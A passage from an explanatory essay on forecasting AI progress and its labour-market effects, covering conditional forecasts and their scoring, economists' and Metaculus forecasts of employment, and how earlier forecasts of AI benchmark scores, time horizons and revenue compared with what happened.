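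The same economists forecast 6% unemployment in 2030 even if AI progresses rapidly, well below the 10–20% in Amodei's warning. They expect AI to reduce employment mostly by making people leave the labour force, so testing the warning against the headline unemployment rate could miss much of the fall in employment they expect.

Comparing the rapid and slow scenarios gives a better estimate of AI's effect than the gap between the two numbers in each cell, because the overall forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress. For 2050, economists' median forecast for the participation rate is 55.0% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow. Karger and colleagues apply that 4.2-point gap to about 270 million American adults, get roughly 11 million people, and round this to the "10 million lost jobs" in their summary. They warn in a footnote that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably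 differ in other ways too.

Conditional forecasts also make it possible to check whether someone's beliefs fit together, because the overall forecast should be close to the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. The weighted average is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

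which matches their overall forecast. (Medians needn't average out so neatly.) Not every individual was so consistent. The researchers wrote to people whose answers clashed and invited them to revise.

### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variation in the forecasts. Imagine picking a scenario at random according to the forecasters' probabilities, then picking a forecaster, then drawing one growth rate from the range that this forecaster thinks possible. Repeated draws would give different growth rates, and the researchers calculated how much of the variance came from each step. These are the economists' results for growth to 2030:

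| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about effects is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about likelihood, which contradicts Cunningham. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only about one point to growth, that 13-point difference changes an overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points, which is why the 0.3% is so small. Economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario itself differed by much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

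The calculation merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so it counts economists' disagreement about which of the two is likelier as disagreement about effects. Their probabilities differ most on these two scenarios, with the middle half of answers for slow progress running from 16.8% to 60%. But growth differs by only 0.6 points between slow and moderate progress, so correcting this would probably move no more than a couple of percentage points of variance from one row to the other.

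A larger problem is that "disagreement about growth within a scenario" includes disagreement about things other than AI, such as immigration or trade. About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from forecasts for slow or moderate progress, where these factors presumably matter most. Respondents may also have pictured different versions of the same scenario. Judging by their written reasons, those who departed from the scenario's description usually assumed faster progress on mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

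Cunningham may also be right about the public debate, which was his subject. It includes heads of AI companies who expect far more than the rapid scenario describes, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not capture such views. Among more typical experts, the evidence favours Karger and colleagues' conclusion. Even LEAP's panel, which thought rapid progress about twice as likely, made similar economic forecasts.

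### The Labor Hub's conditional questions

Metaculus uses conditional questions to test its claim that AI accounts for most of the fall in employment that its forecasters expect. One question supposes that real GDP is growing, which rules out a recession. Another supposes that AI benchmarks stagnate, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level. Metaculus gives these medians for the change in American employment between 2025 and 2035:

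| Condition | June 2026 | December 2026 | Middle half of the December forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Real GDP growth is positive | −1.3% | −1.2% | −10.0% to +5.2% |
| AI benchmarks stagnate | −0.2% | +0.7% | −5.2% to +6.0% |

In December, stagnation raised the median by 2.9 points. The unconditional forecast is 5.7 points below BLS's 2026 projection of 3.5% growth, and 5.3 points below the older projection of 3.1% that Metaculus uses as its baseline. By either measure, stopping AI progress would close about half of the gap, so attributing the gap "mostly" to AI is a little strong. But stagnation isn't the same as having no AI. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* lists the possibility that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.6 could become cheap enough to run for hours, and so replace more workers without any improvement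 in ability. It also lists the possibility that technology shares might crash, which would eliminate jobs for a different reason.

Stagnation raises the lower end of the middle half by about six points but the upper end by only one and a half, a difference the medians don't show. Forecasters seem to see AI progress mainly as a risk of a very large fall in employment, rather than as a cause of a small fall in every case.

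These comparisons are flawed because different people answered different questions. By December, 61 people had forecast employment without a condition, compared with 48 for the stagnation question and 41 for the growth question. If optimists are more likely to answer the stagnation question, the gap between the forecasts reflects who took part. Metaculus has said it will compare answers from the same people, probably its five professional forecasters.

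The dashboard also has no forecast for what happens if benchmarks keep improving. Readers can estimate it only by guessing how likely stagnation is. If we treat the medians as averages, a 10% chance of stagnation implies a fall in employment of about 2.6% with continued progress, and a 30% chance implies 3.5%. Asking for both forecasts would make the guess unnecessary.

### METR's pilot survey

Conditional forecasts can also help people identify what they disagree about. In 2025, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI could greatly speed up AI research. Eight experienced AI forecasters and ten superforecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning a two-year period before 2029 with as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

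The measure of progress was "effective compute". If a new model needs twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power twice as effective, effective compute has risen fourfold. It is hard to decide how much computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model. Under METR's definition, an imaginary panel of experts would decide this by judging the models' economic value.

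The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The result would be very useful if it held in a larger sample, but with eight experts the median is the average of the middle two answers, so one person changing their mind can move it. METR calls the evidence only suggestive.

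The forecasts changed very little when participants assumed that AI would achieve a superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027, and learning that a nearly certain event has happened provides little new information. P(B given A) can never exceed P(B) divided by P(A), so a person who gives acceleration a 20% chance and the RE-Bench score a 90% chance can raise the chance of acceleration to at most about 22% after learning of the score.

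The groups disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when asked to suppose a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained large. Tripling a risk of 0.4%, for example, gives only 1.2%. Their written reasons suggest that they disagreed partly because they interpreted the condition differently. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did.

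### When the condition never happens

Most forecasts with an unlikely condition will never be scored. If the economists are right to give rapid progress a 14% chance, there is an 86% chance that their forecasts for the rapid scenario, the most striking results in the study, will be annulled. Having fewer scored questions also makes it harder to compare forecasters. It took about 336 scored questions to distinguish Ann from Ben, whose forecasts differed by ten points. If each question had a condition with a 14% chance of being met, they would have to answer about 2,400.

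Honesty also becomes cheap to abandon. A forecaster who believes the conditional probability is *q* but reports *p* adds

P(A) × (*p* − *q*)²

to their expected Brier penalty. The rule is still proper, but exaggerating by 20 points costs an average of 0.04 on an ordinary question and only 0.002 if the condition has a 5% chance. Somebody who wants attention more than accuracy can say almost anything about a world they don't expect to see. Karger and colleagues didn't rely on scores for motivation, and offered prizes for the best reasoning instead.

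One remedy is to choose conditions with early deadlines and a probability near 50%. If the condition is "if an AI agent completes a month-long research project by the end of 2027", forecasters learn within about a year which branch will be scored, whereas with "if AI progress is rapid by 2030" they have to wait four years. Organisers can then drop the branch that didn't happen and ask new questions about the one that did. However, an early milestone may be a poor guide to the more distant change that people care about.

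Another remedy is to score the joint event, which always has an answer. Clara's and Dan's beliefs give a probability for each of the four possible combinations:

| What happens | Clara | Dan | Clara's log score | Dan's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, employment falls | 10% | 12% | −2.30 | −2.12 |
| Rapid progress, no fall | 10% | 48% | −2.30 | −0.73 |
| No rapid progress, employment falls | 8% | 4% | −2.53 | −3.22 |
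| No rapid progress, no fall | 72% | 36% | −0.33 | −1.02 |

The log score suits this purpose because it splits exactly into a score for the condition and a score for the branch that came about:

ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A)

In the top row, Clara's −2.30 consists of −1.61 for giving rapid progress only a 20% chance and −0.69 for giving a fall in employment a 50% chance. Dan's −2.12 consists of −0.51 and −1.61 for the same two forecasts. Dan has the better total, although Clara understood the effect on jobs much better. A grader should therefore publish both parts, since the total alone would bring back the problem the conditional forecast was supposed to solve. Asking only about "rapid progress and a fall in employment" would also be inadequate, because Clara gives that 10% and Dan gives it 12%, and a grader couldn't tell from a No which half had failed.

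### Vague conditions and shared causes

A forecast of B conditional on A can be scored only if people can tell whether A happened. Metaculus has a series of questions set "five years after AGI", on subjects from extreme poverty to whether anyone will have uploaded a human mind. The median forecast for the world's yearly economic growth at that point is 7.4%. Growth is easy to look up, but the year to look up depends on when AGI arrived. The date is September 2031 if AGI arrived with Huang's announcement, September 2032 if it arrives when forecasters expect Metaculus's weak AGI question to resolve, and November 2035 if it arrives when they expect the strict one to resolve. Even when the outcome is precise, the condition needs its own deadline, resolution source and judge.

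Even when the condition is clear, a forecast of B given A doesn't show what A would cause, because something else may cause both. Metaculus suggests that two events with a common driver may make a good pair. One question on the Hub, Metaculus' *US employment change vs 2025 given stagnant AI funding*, lists slower displacement of workers as a reason to expect more jobs and a repeat of the dot-com bust as a reason to expect fewer. But investors might also stop funding AI because of a recession that was already destroying jobs.

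Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession. In a recession, AI funding has a 70% chance of stagnating and employment has an 80% chance of falling. Otherwise the chances are 10% and 20%. Suppose also that funding has no effect on employment at all. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

- employment falls if funding stagnates: 58%
- employment falls if funding doesn't stagnate: 25%

A newspaper could easily report this as "AI funding slump would more than double the risk of job losses". That headline would be false even though both forecasts would be well calibrated.

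Stating both branches at least lets readers compare them. A question writer can get closer to the effect of funding by holding the shared cause fixed and asking about employment "if funding stagnates and there is no recession" and "if funding doesn't stagnate and there is no recession". In the example, both answers would be 20%, which correctly shows no effect. But funding has only an 8% chance of stagnating without a recession, so the more informative question will usually go unscored.

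Researchers can also ask about a policy's effect directly. Karger and colleagues did this for six policies, telling respondents to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt them. Economists' median estimate was that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower labour-force participation by 2 percentage points in 2030. A policymaker would want this estimate, but nobody can score it, because America in 2030 will either have the policy or not, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Researchers can score a conditional forecast if its condition occurs, but it answers a slightly different question.

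### Recording an "if" or an "unless"

Commentators make conditional predictions all the time without calling them that. One of the Hub's professional forecasters writes, in a comment that Metaculus quotes, that if AI stagnates the labour market should absorb the changes "without too much loss of employment". A grader could record this as follows:

> **Condition:** by the end of 2027, no new AI model beats the best 2026 score on a named set of benchmarks by more than a stated margin.
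> **Outcome:** US employment in 2030 is no more than 2% below its 2025 level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.
> **Probability if the condition holds:** 85% (the grader's estimate, based on the word "should").
> **Probability if it doesn't:** not stated.

If AI keeps improving, the entry closes as annulled, and the forecaster gets neither credit nor blame. Informal graders tend to get this case wrong. A hostile grader sees that jobs disappeared and marks the prediction as false, although it covered only a world in which AI stopped improving. A friendly one reasons that "if A, then B" can't be false when A never happened, and awards a point. If A has a 20% chance and B would follow only 10% of the time, the prediction is terrible, but the friendly grader would still award it a point with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 82%.

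"Unless" works the same way with the condition reversed, so "B unless A" is a forecast of B given not A. Strictly, it includes no forecast for the case where A occurs, although most listeners will assume that B then becomes less likely. The grader should ask the speaker about that case or leave it blank.

The exception has to be narrow enough to check. Another comment on the Hub predicts mass unemployment by 2035, but allows that public hostility or "some other form of a roadblock" might slow AI down. If the prediction fails, a sympathetic reader will always be able to find a roadblock. A grader could limit the exception to a short list, such as a legal ban on training larger models, and treat everything else as part of the forecast's ordinary uncertainty. In this case the grader doesn't need such a list, because the same forecaster says that mass unemployment is the expectation across all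 scenarios combined. That forecast is unconditional, so the exceptions shouldn't excuse it.

"Either A or B will happen by December" isn't conditional, so it can always resolve, and the grader should score the probability that at least one of the two occurs. Rewriting it afterwards as "B, because A didn't happen" may attribute a claim to the speaker that they didn't make.

A fair record also shows how many predictions the grader annulled because their conditions weren't met. A commentator who made 40 conditional predictions, 36 of which were annulled, has a track record of only four forecasts, though they may have had good reasons for every condition.

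### Many questions in one number

Some subjects are too broad for any single condition or outcome. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes Metaculus's attempt to answer questions such as "How ready will we be for AGI in 2030?" An index combines the forecasts on several narrower questions into one number between −100 and 100. Its author weights each question and decides whether a Yes raises or lowers the index. By July 2026 Metaculus had three indexes, which covered readiness for AGI (8 questions), how fast society is adopting AI (21) and threats to American democracy (40).

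The readiness questions came from a workshop at The Curve, a conference on AI, in November 2024. Participants had to suppose that AGI would arrive in 2030 and choose three things to ask an oracle about the world just before then. After debate, they narrowed the suggestions to eight, and each participant divided ten points among them. Two questions tied for first place. One was about laws requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

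Hickman describes the index as a weighted average of its questions. A formula that fits this description and the scale is

Index = 100 × Σ *w* × *d* × (2*p* − 1) / Σ *w*

where *p* is the forecast probability of Yes, *w* is the question's weight and *d* is +1 if a Yes is good news and −1 if it is bad. With two equally weighted questions on which Yes is good news, forecasts of 50% and 50% give an index of 0. So do forecasts of 100% and 0%. In the first case nobody knows how prepared the world will be, and in the second it will certainly have audits, say, and certainly have no list of incidents. If both safeguards are necessary, the second world isn't halfway ready.

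The weights are harder to defend than the forecasts. In principle, one could derive them from conditional forecasts by asking how much each answer would change a person's view of readiness. Hickman allows this but says that weights can also be "vibes-based", and invites readers to disagree with them. Scoring forecasters on every question in an index doesn't test the weights, because "readiness" never resolves. If the index rises from 10 to 20, forecasters have become more optimistic about some of the questions, but a reader has to check the individual questions to find out which.

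The readiness index also drops its original condition. The workshop supposed that AGI would arrive in 2030, but Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* describes a planned question that is only about whether a global treaty on sharing AI's benefits will exist before 2 January 2030. Suppose AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by then, and the treaty has a 12% chance if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Forecasters should then answer 4.5%, and the index would use that figure, although the probability relevant to readiness is 12%.

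## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Many specific forecasts about AI have now resolved, unlike an index of readiness, which never does. Most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, some by a wide margin. There are far fewer forecasts of what AI would do outside the laboratory, and of these, some predicted too much and others too little.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

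In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up LEAP, recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They worked through four stages over four months. The organisers designed the stages to encourage accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

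The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of these questions were about AI performance on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

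| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving 10% to something that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, but four such results are harder to excuse. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all of them, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But they weren't independent, because the same few companies' models were improving on every test. If the results could only happen together, the chance would be as high as the lowest probability each group gave to any one of them, which was 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. The right figures are somewhere between these two pairs, probably nearer the second. This suggests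 that the superforecasters were too sceptical and the experts were unlucky.

Although the experts gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions help to explain this, since the experts' forecasts were further from the outcome on at least two of them. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

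In both fields, the specialists expected more of their own technology than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI results are weak evidence that AI experts have better judgement, because a general tendency to be optimistic about one's own field would produce the same pattern.

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran an earlier contest in mid-2021 in which professional superforecasters predicted scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they badly underestimated progress, as did forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023. Experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did in those years, the reverse of the tournament result, so neither group has been consistently more accurate.

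Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. This reflects less badly on them than it might seem to, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and predicting no change works well for both. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose a lot.

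The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat extrapolating the trend. Participants did outperform educated members of the public, whose scores were equivalent to the 3rd percentile within the tournament.

The institute also wanted to know whether people who predict the near future well hold particular views about human extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero. But thirty-eight questions are too few to separate forecasters of similar skill, so a modest correlation could easily have gone undetected.

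The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, so its resolution depends on one person's judgment. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Forecasters who expected rapid progress might have done better on the AI questions. One test of this is a survey in which AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, asked 421 people what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less.

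These people were far from typical. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Here are their median forecasts for the best score on each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
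|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This record is much better than the tournament's. Respondents were forecasting only one year ahead instead of nearly three, which must explain some of the difference, and they already expected fast progress.

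The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it pooled two groups that had missed in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Errors often partly cancel when forecasts are pooled, which is a good reason to use a median, but this doesn't mean that any particular forecaster foresaw the score.

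The forecasts for Cybench were the furthest off, and they were too low. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were too high. Respondents reasoned that companies were training their models specifically for this kind of problem, and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI's analyst thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that the score had stopped at 81%.

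Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, so these respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been. However, fewer than half of all respondents gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that since respondents were about right on the benchmark scores, the world is "naively" on track for human-level machines in 2030, their median date. But respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well, and their average forecasting score was slightly, though not significantly, better. If people with very different dates for human-level AI can predict next year's benchmark scores equally well, those scores are weak evidence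 of which date is right.

### Money, danger and public concern

The rest of the survey asked about AI's wider effects, and the forecasts were worse. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained it. Respondents underestimated revenue even though they thought AI might soon transform the world.

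In contrast, respondents overestimated how much the public would care about AI. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Respondents expected that share to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it was about 0.6%. Some had expected job losses or safety fears to cause a sudden rise in concern.

Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels in its "preparedness framework", the company's system for classifying what its models could help people do.

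| Area, and the change in level | Median probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Annulled | – |

Respondents' forecasts about weapons were wrong mainly because they doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training. Many argued, apparently correctly, that models would not devise truly novel threats. But a model could meet OpenAI's criteria for the high level just by helping beginners, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

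The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. The persuasion question has no score because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. If OpenAI had kept the category, the average would have been 0.23 with the level left at medium, or 0.28 with the level raised. Whether the forecasters did better than the 50% baseline therefore depended on how OpenAI revised its framework. Three or four questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy either way.

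### Trouble with the answers

The survey's other results also have problems, which Epoch AI discloses. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The tasks' theoretical maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82 across all seven. The average maximum for five tasks could be between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are missing, so a five-task score isn't quite what people had forecast. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might also have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

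For OSWorld, Epoch AI first published a result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The revision doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6, yet the article still calls the forecast fairly close. The test also changed after respondents made their forecasts at the start of the year. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and revised more later, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can also change.

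On FrontierMath, the 24% score that respondents saw for o3 came from OpenAI's own testing, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best figure for the same model was 18.7%.

The survey's revenue question gave $4.7 billion as the current total, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Someone who accepted the survey's figure and forecast $16 billion expected revenue to grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline explains at most two fifths of the error. The rest came from failing to foresee that revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year.

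Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, so he left himself off the leaderboard.

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people. The survey closed on 25 January, and final results won't be available until the year is over.

### How long a task can AI complete by the end of 2026?

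Newer evidence from LEAP's expert panel so far also points to underestimation. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 had already reached the 2030 figure of 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

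A reader's comment on that report makes the miss look smaller. The section had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were still wrong, but a miss of about three problems sounds much less dramatic than "five years early".

In April and May 2026, LEAP's members forecast METR's 80% time horizon, a measure that many AI forecasters follow. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person would need. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures how difficult the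 tasks are. AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This exceeded the public's forecast and was within 20 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of 2026 left. Several stronger models have come out since, so all three medians are almost certainly too low. The experts had also expected an 8-hour horizon by 2030, while the superforecasters expected it by 2028.

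The LEAP question is less certain to resolve neatly. In August METR's page had no figure newer than May's, and METR warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few long tasks. In November METR released a new version. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes tasks that would take people far longer, and that progress is still exponential on some abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the full title continues that they "are getting harder to measure". Whoever resolves the LEAP question may have to choose between a time horizon measured on the old tasks and one measured on the new.

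Even the figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes depends on METR's method. For most tasks, METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting people who tried and failed would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. If that range applies to the 80% measure, Mythos Preview was already at 4 to 4.6 hours in May, and the experts' forecast for December was wrong before they finished making it. A larger but plausible error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time hardly changes under any of these variations, so it is safer to forecast than the horizon itself.

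Forecasters who extend the trend also assume that each doubling of the time horizon is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The assumption holds up well outside that range, so it shouldn't have misled anyone forecasting from a baseline of 1.5 hours.

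Good forecasters have made the same error as the panel. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The record then was about 5 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this a little in case progress was speeding up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a new guess of more than 100 hours, if the horizon can still be measured. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so her original forecast might never resolve clearly.

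### Do high scores mean useful work?

The underestimates so far are mostly of test results, and a forecaster who underestimated those could still have been about right about how useful AI would be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using an index of benchmark results, he estimates that the best models would have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, nearly eight times the LEAP experts' forecast for December. He then compares this with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own staff's research tasks, and gets ratios of 133 to one for OpenAI and 177 to one for Google. These imply horizons of only about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

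A gap that wide probably has several causes. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from one measure to another. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success. But METR accepts that its own tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, since they come with full instructions and a computer can mark the answers.

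Other tests on realistic work are consistent with Naam. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

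Customers paid nearly five times as much for AI in 2025 as the year before, which is hard to explain if AI is impressive only on tests. One possible explanation is that people will pay for a tool that does a tenth of their job well, and hundreds of millions of them may do so long before it can replace anyone. Revenue would then measure how many people find AI somewhat useful, while a time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete on its own. A forecaster could underestimate both and still be right that office work has changed little.

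In these few results, forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI companies control most directly, their models' abilities and their sales, and to overestimate how quickly the public would react. The evidence about public reaction comes from a single question about public concern.

### Metaculus and the choice of questions

The choice of questions can change how accurate forecasts appear, even when nobody disputes the answers. Metaculus (2023) reviewed its own AI forecasts after a critic described their accuracy on yes-or-no questions as "near chance". The critic's Brier score of 0.237 came from a small subset of the questions. Metaculus calculated a score of 0.207 for all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, and the critic's side had come to accept that figure for the full set. The review also covered 88 questions with numerical answers.

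| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction, a median that favours recent forecasts | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline of total ignorance | 0.25 | 0.172 |

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to numbers. Rescale the possible answers to run from 0 to 1, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability the forecaster gives to the answer being *x* or less. If the true answer is *o*, then

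CRPS = ∫₀¹ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*o* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is *x* or less and 0 otherwise. This amounts to asking "Will it be *x* or less?" for every possible *x* and averaging the Brier scores. Someone who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly gets 0.083 if the answer falls in the middle of the range and 0.333 if it falls at either end. On Metaculus's questions this approach averaged 0.172, so the community's 0.096 was 44% better. On yes-or-no questions it beat ignorance by only 17%.

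Metaculus was right that the community's score of 0.207 is better than chance. It pointed out that even perfectly calibrated forecasters would have scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time on these questions through bad luck. But answering 50% to every question is a weak baseline. If the AI questions resolved Yes at Metaculus's usual rate, a forecaster who answered 29% to every question would have matched the community's score. The Metaculus Prediction's score of 0.182 is better evidence of skill.

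The 64 questions covered AI's abilities as well as funding, legislation, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research topics. A forecaster can do well on such a mix by expecting most dramatic things not to happen, but that approach would have produced badly wrong forecasts on MATH and MMLU. Forecasters tend to do better on benchmarks by expecting large gains, because researchers build benchmarks to be hard for current models and companies then work to raise the scores.

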